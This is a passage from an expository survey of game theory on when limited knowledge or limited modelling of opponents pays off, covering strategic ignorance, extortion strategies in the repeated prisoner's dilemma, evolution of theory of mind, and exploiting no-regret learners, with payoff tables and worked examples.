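The two experiments rely on different mechanisms. In the demand game, the first player asks for less because asking for more no longer works. The same would be true of two programs that cared only about their own points. In the Cologne experiment, the proposer's ignorance helps because people reject offers they think were badly meant, and they are less sure of this when the proposer didn't know what she was offering. If responders cared only about money, they would accept €1 in every version, and the proposer's ignorance would make no difference.

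Ignorance about other matters can invite exploitation. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to opponents who did not know how much money there was to divide. They also describe one by Poulsen and Tan in which responders set the lowest offer they would accept, and proposers could look at this minimum before making an offer. A third of the proposers didn't look and offered half. Those who looked offered exactly the minimum, but responders had set higher minimums than they did when proposers could not look. The ability to look therefore had a disadvantage for proposers, as it did for the first player in the card game with peeking.

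### An auction in which a bidder refuses to read

Governments, platforms and firms often choose what information to give others to influence what they do. Economists call this information design, and most of their models assume that people take in whatever the designer provides. Taneva and Wiseman (2025) drop this assumption in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*. Before the game starts, each player in their model publicly and irrevocably decides whether to look at the information meant for them.

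In their opening example, a government agency needs an internet connection and runs an auction between a small company and a large one. Two technical solutions are equally likely to suit the agency. The agency can't tell which one it needs, but it can publish a report that would let the bidders work it out. The small company can invest in one solution beforehand, which lets it bid low, or invest in neither and bid high. The large company does not invest and only decides how high to bid. The small company's payoff comes first in each cell.

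| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **Small company invests in the right solution** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Small company does not invest** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Small company invests in the wrong solution** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

The agency gets 1 if the small company invests in the right solution and the large one bids low, and nothing otherwise. A full report seems to produce the outcome the agency wants. If the small company has read it, investing in the right solution is its best action whatever the large company does (it gets 3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0). The large company therefore bids low, and each company gets 1.

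But suppose the small company shows that it has not read the report, perhaps by submitting its bid before the report comes out. If it invested now, it would have an even chance of choosing the right solution. Investing would bring it 1.5 on average against a high bid and −0.5 against a low bid, compared with 2 and 0 for not investing, so it will not invest. The large company can see this and bids high, so both companies get 2 and the agency gets nothing. The free, accurate report would have given the agency everything it wanted if both companies had been obliged to read it.

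The agency can recover part of its loss by making its information worth having. For example, it could commit to a lottery:

- With probability 40%, it tells the small company which solution it needs and tells the large company that it has done so.
- With probability 40%, it tells the small company and leaves the large one in the dark.
- With probability 20%, it tells neither of them anything.

If the large company hears nothing, there is a one-in-three chance that the small company also knows nothing and will not invest. High and low bids are then each worth two thirds on average to the large company, so it is willing to bid high. The small company gets 1, 3 and 2 in the three situations, an average of 2. It would also get 2 by refusing, so it is willing to look, and the agency gets the outcome it wants 40% of the time.

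This lottery works by raising what a player gets from looking. Taneva and Wiseman describe a second remedy that lowers what a player gets from refusing to look, by giving the other players information that would help them punish the refusal. This doesn't help the agency, because a small company that hasn't read the report won't invest no matter what anyone else knows, and the large company's best response is then a high bid.

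As a remedy, a designer may have to provide information that would be redundant or even counterproductive if everyone had to look. The option to refuse may still make all the players worse off, despite the best efforts of a designer who only wants them to do well. Taneva and Wiseman also show that in two standard models, one of speculators attacking a currency and one of two players deciding whether to invest, at least one player refuses the information that would be best if everyone had to look.

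As in the card game, the refusal works only if it is public and final, because the large company would otherwise assume that its rival had looked. The small company declines to learn a fact about the customer, but it is not ignorant of its rival in any way. It profits because the large company predicts what an uninformed bidder will do.

### Keeping a threat or a promise believable

Sometimes a party benefits from knowing less about the other party. Taneva and Wiseman mention earlier work on the hold-up problem, in which a supplier might need to buy a machine that is useful to only one customer. Once he has bought it, a customer who knows his running costs can offer a price that barely covers them, so he never earns back the price of the machine. He foresees this and doesn't buy it. If the customer has publicly given up the means of learning his costs, she can't set her offer so close to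 them, which may leave him enough profit to justify buying the machine.

A similar argument applies to threats. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that an employer may be worse off when it becomes cheaper to learn about a worker's performance, because she then finds it harder to commit to threats. Better information gives her reasons to relent, and the worker can foresee that she will.

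As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose half of all workers are able. An able worker succeeds 90% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't. The other workers always fail. A worker values keeping the job at 10 and avoiding hard work at 4.

If the employer sees only that the job has failed, she concludes that the worker is probably not able, because able workers account for only one failure in eleven when they work hard. She dismisses him, since a new worker has an even chance of being able. An able worker who foresees this can raise his chance of keeping the job from 40% to 90% by working hard. That increase is worth 5 to him, which outweighs the effort, so he works hard.

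Now suppose she can easily find out why the job failed. If she learns the worker is able, she will want to keep him even if she also learns he was lazy, because the failure is in the past and a replacement would be worse on average. The able worker knows he will keep his job either way, so he stops working hard and his success rate falls to 40%.

Being unable to look makes the employer's threat of dismissal credible, but it also means she dismisses one able worker in ten for bad luck. Staying at a distance is worthwhile only if the workers' extra effort makes up for such losses. She must also keep her distance after a failure. A promise not to investigate would do little to ensure this, because that is when she is most tempted to find out whether the worker is worth keeping. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information can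 strengthen a worker's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to limited opponent modelling as an advantage. The employer forgoes a better model of the worker and gains because the worker behaves differently toward an employer who lacks one. As in Chicken, knowing more would lead the employer to back down.

### The envelope game

Not looking can make a partner seem more reliable as well as more intimidating. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) begins with the observation that people like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are warier of one who first asks how long it is. Both may end up doing the work, but the second would presumably have refused if the paper had been long enough.

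In each round of their two-player envelope game, the first player receives a sealed envelope with the amount she would gain by defecting written inside. This temptation is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. The second player sees both decisions and either continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

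| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| She defects when the temptation is low | *c*ₗ | *d* |
| She defects when the temptation is high | *c*ₕ | *d* |

Here *a* and *b* are positive, *d* is negative, and defecting always benefits her more in the current round than cooperating (*c*ₕ > *c*ₗ > *a*). The harm to him is large enough that he would rather have no relationship than one with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0).

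Suppose he ends the relationship if she ever opens the envelope. If she always cooperates without looking, she can expect *a*/(1 − *w*) in total. If she opens it, she loses the future anyway, so she may as well defect and take whatever the envelope offers. Without opening it, she could also defect and take the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \;\ge\; p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h$$

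Suppose instead that he doesn't mind her looking and leaves only if she defects. She will then sometimes know that the temptation is high, and she will cooperate only if the relationship is worth at least as much to her. This condition, *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ, is harder to meet because it involves the largest temptation instead of the average one.

For example, suppose cooperation brings each of them 1 per round and *w* is 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5 to her. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, which averages 3.6, and he loses 5 if she defects. With the envelope closed, she does better to cooperate, because the relationship is worth more than the average temptation. But if she could look without penalty, she would defect whenever the temptation was 10. He would then average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per round and would be right to leave her.

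Only the first player's defections hurt the second player, but Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that she looks in the envelope, he does better by paying attention to whether she does. They also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, as they would through imitation or evolution. When the payoffs made cooperation without looking an equilibrium, it emerged from many random starting points. Other populations ended up with first players who always defected and second players who mostly left at once, which is always an equilibrium.

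#### A version without repeated dealings

In the repeated game, the first player keeps cooperating because she would otherwise lose future rounds. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that not looking can win trust even if the two players will never meet again. In this version, she first decides, while he watches, whether to open the envelope. He then either leaves, in which case both get 0, or stays and lets her choose whether to cooperate.

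The payoffs are a little different. When the temptation is low, cooperating is now in her own interest, so *c*ₕ > *a* > *c*ₗ. If *d*ₕ is what he gets when she defects under a high temptation, she cooperates without looking when

$$\frac{c_h-a}{c_h-c_l} \;\le\; p \;<\; \frac{-d_h}{b-d_h}$$

Suppose cooperation gives her 2 and him 1. Defecting gives her 1 when the temptation is low and 4 when it is high, and if she defects when it is high, he gets −9. The condition then requires *p* to be at least 2/3 and below 9/10. Suppose *p* is 0.8. If she looks, she will cooperate four times out of five and defect the fifth, which gives him an average of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so he leaves and she gets nothing. If she doesn't look, defecting would give her an average of 1.6 and cooperating gives her 2, so she cooperates and he can safely stay.

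Below the lower limit, high temptations are so common that she would defect even without looking, so he leaves whether or not she looks. Above the upper limit, they are so rare that he stays even if she looks. Not looking therefore matters most when serious betrayals are uncommon but would harm him greatly and benefit her only slightly. It works only if she cannot open the envelope after he has decided to stay, because otherwise she could defect whenever the temptation was high.

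#### Evidence from people, and what kind of ignorance it concerns

Some experiments support the prediction that people trust uncalculating cooperators more. Hoffman and colleagues cite one in which participants read about people who had returned lost wallets, and thought better of those who did so without hesitating. Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested the idea with real choices in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). In their first experiment, participants could help someone with or without first checking exactly what it would cost them. The second experiment measured calculation by how long participants spent deciding. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they had decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than those who calculated first, and the uncalculating cooperators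 were in fact more trustworthy.

The second finding matters for the theory because a signal that everyone could send equally easily would soon stop being informative. The finding doesn't show that declining to look made anyone trustworthy, since trustworthy people may be less inclined to check.

In the standard envelope game, the first player chooses not to learn how tempted she would be to defect. She may still have an excellent model of her partner, and she needs at least a rough one to know that he will leave if she looks. The theory and experiments are therefore evidence that visible ignorance can signal reliability. They support limiting one's model of other agents only indirectly, to the extent that such a model would reveal when cheating them is advantageous.

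Hoffman and colleagues do consider a variant closer to this, in which the chance of another round varies. The first player can choose whether to learn how likely she is to meet her partner again, and so whether he will be able to reward or punish her. They suggest that people may have learned not to ask who is watching, so that others can rely on them even when no one is. In a laboratory experiment they cite, participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could return the favour.

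## Simple players against more capable ones

People who choose not to look can change their minds, so their refusals have to be public and final. A player who is unable to model others is committed by that limit and doesn't have to promise anything. The rock on the gas pedal is the extreme case. Game theorists have mostly studied very simple machines, which are a little more capable than the rock and play the same game many times against an opponent who can learn how they work.

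### Finite automata

The usual model of a simple player is a finite automaton. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) defines an automaton for repeated games as having a fixed number of internal states, including a starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's last action. The number of states measures how much the automaton can remember.

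Grim trigger, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, needs two states. It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, also needs only two states. The other player can return it to cooperation by cooperating, whereas nothing gets grim trigger out of its punishing state. An automaton is connected if the other player can move it from any state to any other, so tit-for-tat is connected and grim trigger is not.

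### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, studied an endlessly repeated game between a player who can use only connected automata and one who can use any strategy. They proved that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other, whichever automaton the opponent has picked. The unrestricted player experiments until it is clear how the automaton responds, then repeats the sequence of moves that gives the highest average payoff. The experiments don't lower this average, because a limited number of bad rounds doesn't affect the average over an endless game.

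The paper's subtitle is "The tyranny of the weak" because the simple player can exploit the more capable player's dominant strategy, which is to learn his automaton and respond to it as well as she can. He knows she will do this, so he picks the automaton whose best response suits him. In repeated Chicken, he enters a one-state automaton that always goes straight. Once she has learned this, her best response is to swerve every time, so he earns 4 a round and she earns 2. Even if she crashes ten times before giving up, he averages 3.97 over 1,000 rounds and she averages 1.99.

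In a single race, a rock helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it beforehand. Over many rounds, the other driver can find out about it by crashing, so the first driver does not have to announce it.

The same approach works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects), he might enter this invented three-state automaton.

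| State | Action | Next state if she cooperates | Next state if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give (start) | Cooperate | Take | Penalty |
| Take | Defect | Give | Take |
| Penalty | Defect | Take | Penalty |

If she always cooperates, she alternates between getting 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. If she defects whenever the automaton cooperates, she gets 4, but then has to cooperate for two rounds while it defects before it cooperates again, so she averages 1.33. If she always defects, she gets 1. So she cooperates, and he averages 3.5, more than he would get from mutual cooperation.

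Threatening to defect until he enters a fairer automaton would not help her, because he has already made his choice and defecting would only lose her money. She would have done better as a simpler player. If he had known from the start that she would play grim trigger, his best choice would have been an automaton that always cooperates, and both would have averaged 3.

Simplicity alone is not an advantage. An automaton that always swerves is as simple as one that always goes straight, but against a learner it earns 2 while she earns 4. For a simple automaton to have an advantage, the person choosing it must consider how the learner will respond, even though the automaton itself does not model her.

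### What a learner can and cannot find out

If he can also use automata that are not connected, she no longer has a dominant strategy. Suppose he has entered either grim trigger or a one-state automaton that always cooperates. She cannot tell them apart without defecting. She does best against the unconditional cooperator by defecting in every round, which gets her 4 a round. But a single defection against grim trigger reduces her payoff from 3 a round to 1 for the rest of the game, so no strategy is best against both.

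In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it may punish a player forever for an early move. To handle such opponents, they give the learner a grace period and compare her strategy only with those that share its opening moves. By that standard, one strategy is eventually the best against every finite automaton.

A more capable player may have to search for a long time before she benefits. A 21-state automaton can defect until she plays one particular sequence of 20 moves, and then cooperate for as long as she defects. There are more than a million such sequences, so however she searches, at least one automaton of this kind will keep defecting for over a million rounds. She gets at most 1 a round until she finds the sequence, and 4 a round afterwards.

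In zero-sum games the weak player's advantage disappears. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* also proves that the unrestricted player can push an automaton's long-run payoff down to the most it can guarantee itself, whether or not the automaton is connected. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the unrestricted player wins 1 from the automaton if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Once she can predict an automaton that never randomises, she wins every round.

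Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference between the two games to rewards and punishments. In matching pennies, a player who can foresee her opponent's next move gets 1 whatever he plays, so he can't make her regret anything she did earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, she can get 4 in a round if he cooperates but only 1 if he defects, so he can train her by choosing when to cooperate. The table compares what she can achieve in the two games, including when his strategy can be any program that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation.

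| His strategy | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Repeated matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite automaton that does not randomise | She eventually does as well as possible, but the rounds she needs can grow exponentially with the number of states | She does as well as possible, and the rounds she needs grow only polynomially |
| Any polynomial-time program | Against at least one, every program she could use falls at least 1 point a round short of the best response | One program does as well as possible against all of them |

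Random moves complicate even matching pennies, since Fortnow and Whang describe a randomising automaton against which no strategy is optimal.

### Losing a threat by becoming more capable

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) penalises players for the computation they use, instead of ruling out complicated strategies. Reducing this penalty for a player can leave him worse off. In one example, two players each decide whether to factor a large number, and the payoffs have the structure of the game Chicken.

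| | Other factors | Other does not factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Do not factor** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

The first player's ordinary computer cannot factor the number, but the second player's quantum computer can do it without reducing her payoff. She has to factor it because otherwise both lose 10, so the first player gets 3 and she gets 1.

Now suppose he is also offered a free quantum computer. She no longer has to do the factoring, and the game has two further equilibria. In one, he factors and she does not, which gives him a payoff of 1. In the other, each factors with probability 11/13, and he again averages 1. Seeman compares the worst equilibrium before the change with the worst one after it, and concludes that the player would refuse the computer.

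That comparison is pessimistic, since the outcome that gives him 3 is still an equilibrium. But Seeman also gives a game with only one equilibrium both before and after the change. There, the first player receives a subsidy of 2 for playing "up".

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up, without the subsidy** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Up, with the subsidy** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

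Without the subsidy, down is better for him whatever she does, so she plays left and he gets 3. With it, up is better whatever she does, so she plays right and he gets 0. The subsidy never lowers his payoff from any pair of actions, but it leaves him worse off because it removes his implicit threat to play down. Seeman proves that this cannot happen in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always have the same total.

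The first player could keep his 3 in the factoring game by taking the quantum computer in secret. Seeman considers a related deception, in which people pretend to be weak. A school gives its students a ten-question test and puts anyone who answers at least seven in an honours class, which they can pass only by working hard. Slow students stop at six because the remaining questions take more effort than the reward is worth. Moderate students would find it worthwhile to answer all ten, but they also stop at six, because they can then pass the regular class without working. The school never discovers its mistake, since everyone it puts in the honours class passes.

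### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The three-state automaton above exploits a player who responds well to it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of simple strategies that do the same. They derive most of their results for prisoner's dilemmas in general, but their numerical examples use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

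An extortioner remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. A player's surplus is their average payoff minus the 1 they would get from mutual defection. The extortioner chooses a factor, say 3, and plays a strategy that makes his surplus three times his opponent's, whatever she does. The table shows one such strategy.

| Last round | Chance that he cooperates now | Change from last round | His surplus minus three times hers |
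|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| He cooperated, she defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| He defected, she cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column compares his chance of cooperating now with what he did last time, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In a long game his rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so that column also averages zero, which means his average surplus is exactly three times hers.

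In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can choose a strategy that gains him three points above a score of 1 for every point his opponent gains above it. She can hold them both to 1 by always defecting, but she does best by always cooperating, which gives her 1.91 and him 3.73. Remembering more rounds does not help her, because Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy with a one-round memory.

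#### Whether it helps to understand the extortioner

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if she adjusts her strategy to raise her own score without considering that her opponent has a strategy he might change. In their simulations, such players improved their scores in small steps against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the extortioner ended up with his maximum score of 3.94 and the evolutionary player with 1.59, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. Learning algorithms that respond only to their own rewards can be vulnerable in a similar way.

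A player with a theory of mind can see extortion as an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. She can withhold cooperation until the extortioner lowers his extortion factor. But this works only if he is paying attention and can change his strategy. If he is a fixed program, or has left his strategy running and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, she only hurts herself by resisting.

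#### How people responded

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs without knowing it was a program. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were "generous", meaning they also rewarded cooperation but were designed never to earn more than their partner. Students could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced.

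| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation over all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students' cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Program's average earnings per round | €0.192 (strong), €0.208 (mild) | €0.237 (strong), €0.235 (mild) |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them twice as often. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds. A student who reduced cooperation by 10% lost about €0.011 a round and cost a strong extortioner about €0.029.

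Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment, and more than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity may explain part of it. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after a round of mutual defection, so a student who just copied the program's last move would have ended up stuck in mutual defection without meaning to punish anyone.

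People's resistance also seems to depend on whom they think they are playing. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew that their opponent was a computer and played more rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Participants eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since there is no point in holding out against a program that cannot change its strategy. But the extra rounds also gave participants more time to learn that cooperating earned them more.

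*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to get more than their partners, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

### Whether evolution favours better models of others

If simple players can exploit sophisticated ones, natural selection might not favour ever-better models of other minds. Researchers have studied this in populations where players of different types meet at random and the types that earn more become more common.

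Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, considered a population that plays the same game repeatedly. The simplest players each have a built-in action. Smarter players know how common each type is and can work out what less smart players will do. In a game that never changes, a player whose built-in action happens to be right earns as much as one who reasons her way to the same action, and avoids whatever effort the reasoning takes.

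#### Simple types that survive

*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) uses player types based on how people play unfamiliar games in experiments. Type 0 picks an action at random. Type 1 assumes that everyone else is type 0 and chooses the best response. Each higher type assumes that everyone else is a lower type, knows the relative frequencies of those types, and responds accordingly. Most people in experiments behave like type 1 or 2.

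In games structured like Chicken, a population of a single type is never stable. When too many players go straight, those who swerve earn more, however they reached that decision, and the reverse holds when too many swerve. The population settles where both actions earn the same, so no type has an advantage over another. If players cannot recognise each other's types, higher types do take over in what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, where the best move is always to be slightly more cunning than the opponent.

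Recognising the other player's type can remove this advantage. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 2 and 200. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus 2 for the player who claimed less and minus 2 for the other. A type 1 player, expecting a random claim, asks for 196. Suppose a higher type can recognise a lower one, but not the other way round. A type 2 player then asks for 195 and gets 197, while the type 1 player gets 193. But when two type 2 players meet, they recognise each other as equals and play the game's only equilibrium, in which both ask for 2.

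| | Against type 1 | Against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 earns** | 2 | 193 |
| **Type 2 earns** | 197 | 2 |

When nearly everyone is type 2, a type 1 player earns almost a hundred times as much as the others. Mohlin describes this as a commitment advantage. The simple player is committed to a high claim, and a player who can see this has no reason to claim much less.

*Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) also found that lower types survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions, using a slightly different hierarchy in which each type responds only to the type immediately below it. The result depends on what players can observe. Mohlin acknowledges that a modeller could make almost any departure from rationality survive with arbitrary assumptions about observation, but argues that a good theory of mind is just what allows players to notice how others think.

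Devaine and colleagues also let their simulated players evolve, without penalizing deeper reasoning. When the players only played hide and seek, the most sophisticated type took over. When they only played battle of the sexes, the population settled into a mixture of first-order and second-order players. Zero-order players died out in both cases. In environments that mixed the two games, the longer each pair played together, the smaller the share of cooperative encounters needed to keep the lower orders in the population.

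Their simulations suggest why second-order reasoning is enough for coordination. When two second-order players meet in the battle of the sexes, one comes to believe she is facing a zero-order player, and the other that she is facing a first-order player. Both are wrong, but because their mistakes differ, one adapts to the other and they coordinate well.

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) also finds that errors help limited reasoners. It studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Players who reason only a few steps ahead can flourish, but only if they sometimes make mistakes in their reasoning.

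#### When the games keep changing

Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reach the opposite conclusion, that sophistication wins even if it has a small drawback. Their players take turns and can see all earlier moves, but they do not know what the others want. New outcomes keep appearing, so the players keep facing new games.

In the simplest version, the first player chooses left or right, and the second player then picks one of two outcomes on that side. A naive first player treats each new combination of outcomes as a new problem and can use only her own payoffs to decide. A sophisticated one has watched which outcomes second players prefer, and can apply this to combinations she has never met. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 100 million ways to fill the game's four end points, but she only has to learn the second player's preferences over 4,950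 pairs of outcomes.

Whether sophisticated players take over depends on how quickly new outcomes appear. Robalino and Robson suppose that when there are *n* outcomes, people play about *n*^α games before the next one appears. When each player has two options, sophisticated players take over if α is between 1 and 3. Below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn the others' preferences. Above 3, naive players have already seen most of the games they meet, at least in some positions, so even a small penalty for sophistication might give naive players the advantage.

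The disagreement with Stahl arises because a built-in action can be right by luck in one fixed game, but no built-in rule is right in an endless series of new games. Robalino and Robson present their result as an answer to Stahl on this point.

Players face unfamiliar games in both Robalino and Robson's model and Mohlin's. The important difference is whether anyone responds to a player's sophistication. Robalino and Robson assume large populations and random matching, so no individual can build a reputation or gain by misleading later opponents. A sophisticated player predicts the choice of someone who moves after her and simply takes the outcome he prefers, whether or not she foresaw it. Her position is therefore close to that of Good's lone decision maker, for whom better information cannot hurt on average. When players can recognise each other's sophistication in Mohlin's version of the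 traveller's dilemma, a sophisticated player loses this protection, because her equals recognise her and lower their claims to 2.

Whether more sophisticated players have an advantage can depend on what we assume equally capable players do when they recognise each other. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that infers what kind of agent it has met and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In their evolutionary simulations, this agent led cooperation to emerge.

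## Learning and tournament play: when a model of the opponent can be exploited

An agent trying to identify what kind of opponent it faces must rely on the opponent's behaviour. An opponent who knows this can behave one way until the agent learns to expect it, then profit by switching. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, calls this the problem of being taught and exploited.

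*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes a game in which such teaching works well. The table shows a version of it, with the teacher's payoff first in each cell.

| | Program plays left | Program plays middle | Program plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Teacher plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

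Suppose the program starts with left. After each round it adds up what each option would have earned so far and plays the one with the highest total. The teacher plays top for 50 rounds. The totals are then 5 for left, −50 for middle and 0 for right, so the program is still playing left.

The teacher now plays bottom for another 50 rounds. Left loses 1 a round, and after six rounds its total has fallen below right's, so the program switches to right. Middle would be the best response to bottom, but its total is so low after the first half that it doesn't catch up before the game ends. The teacher therefore gets 2 in each of the last 44 rounds, or 88 in total.

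She could not have got this by announcing her strategy. If she announced that she would play bottom more than half the time, the program would play middle and she would lose 2 a round. The most she can average with any announced mixture of top and bottom is 0.

The program ends up with −1. If it had known her plan, it could have earned 55 by playing left in the first half and middle in the second.

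### Learning without regret

The program did well by a common standard called regret, which is the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, if the other player had made the same moves. Playing middle or right in every round would have earned the program 0, so its regret is only 1. A learning algorithm is called "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. Several popular no-regret algorithms mostly play whatever has done best so far, as this program does. Deng and colleagues prove that the teacher's plan works against all of them and earns her an average of nearly 1 per round in a long game.

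They also prove that a teacher facing any no-regret learner can get about as much as a leader who announces her strategy in advance. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that another option always matches or beats. The teacher repeats the leader's strategy until the learner adapts. In repeated Chicken, she goes straight every time, like the one-state automaton described earlier, and the learner learns to swerve. She hasn't deceived it, since swerving is its best response to her play, and its regret is close to zero.

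A teacher can't do much better than a leader if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The learner can also protect itself by meeting a stricter standard called "no swap regret", which requires it to compare each action it played with the alternatives over just the rounds in which it played that action. In the example, the program played right 44 times, and middle would have earned 1 more each time. A program that had checked for this would have moved to middle, and the teacher's plan would have failed.

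The no-regret standard calculates regret as if the other player's moves were fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so each act of cooperation adds 1 to a player's regret. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting almost all the time. Nobody can extort cooperation from it, but it also defects against tit-for-tat and earns about 1 a round, instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating steadily.

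The learning algorithm *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) meets two other standards. It learns to play optimally against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and it reaches a Nash equilibrium against copies of itself. Neither standard covers a teacher who changes her behaviour halfway through.

#### Recent work on exploiting learners

In zero-sum games, a learner is less vulnerable to an opponent who knows how it learns. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper leans towards the side that has been most rewarding to cover. A kicker who knows this rule can choose a side partly to influence where the goalkeeper leans next time. But the goalkeeper loses whatever the kicker gains, so his regret limits her advantage, and her advantage per kick has to shrink towards zero.

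Her total advantage can still keep growing. If the goalkeeper uses a standard learning rule, it can grow with the square root of the number of kicks, so a hundred times as many kicks produce ten times the gain. Real goalkeepers work from imperfect records, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that under fairly general conditions the errors don't make them harder to manipulate, provided the kicker knows the learning rule.

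Other recent work examines how hard the teacher's task is. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan against a learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows, by reduction from a known hard graph problem, that finding such a plan can be intractable. A teacher may also have to experiment to find out what the learner wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that a learner can set itself a regret budget and use it to frustrate these experiments.

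### Copying success instead of predicting

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 681 people, most of them over the internet, played against learning programs. Each person ran one firm and a program ran the other, and both chose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296 a round. If one firm leads with 54 units and the other follows with 27, the leader earns 1,458 and the follower 729. The players knew that they faced a computer but not which of five rules it used.

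| Program's rule | How people did against it |
|---|---|
| Best response to the person's last output | They gained a clear lead almost at once |
| Fictitious play, a best response to all past outputs | They gained a similar lead, but more slowly |
| Trial and error, continuing in a direction while profit rises | They also came out ahead |
| Reinforcement, repeating outputs that have paid well | They had the highest profits of all, but needed luck |
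| Imitation of whichever firm earned more last time | They earned less than the program |

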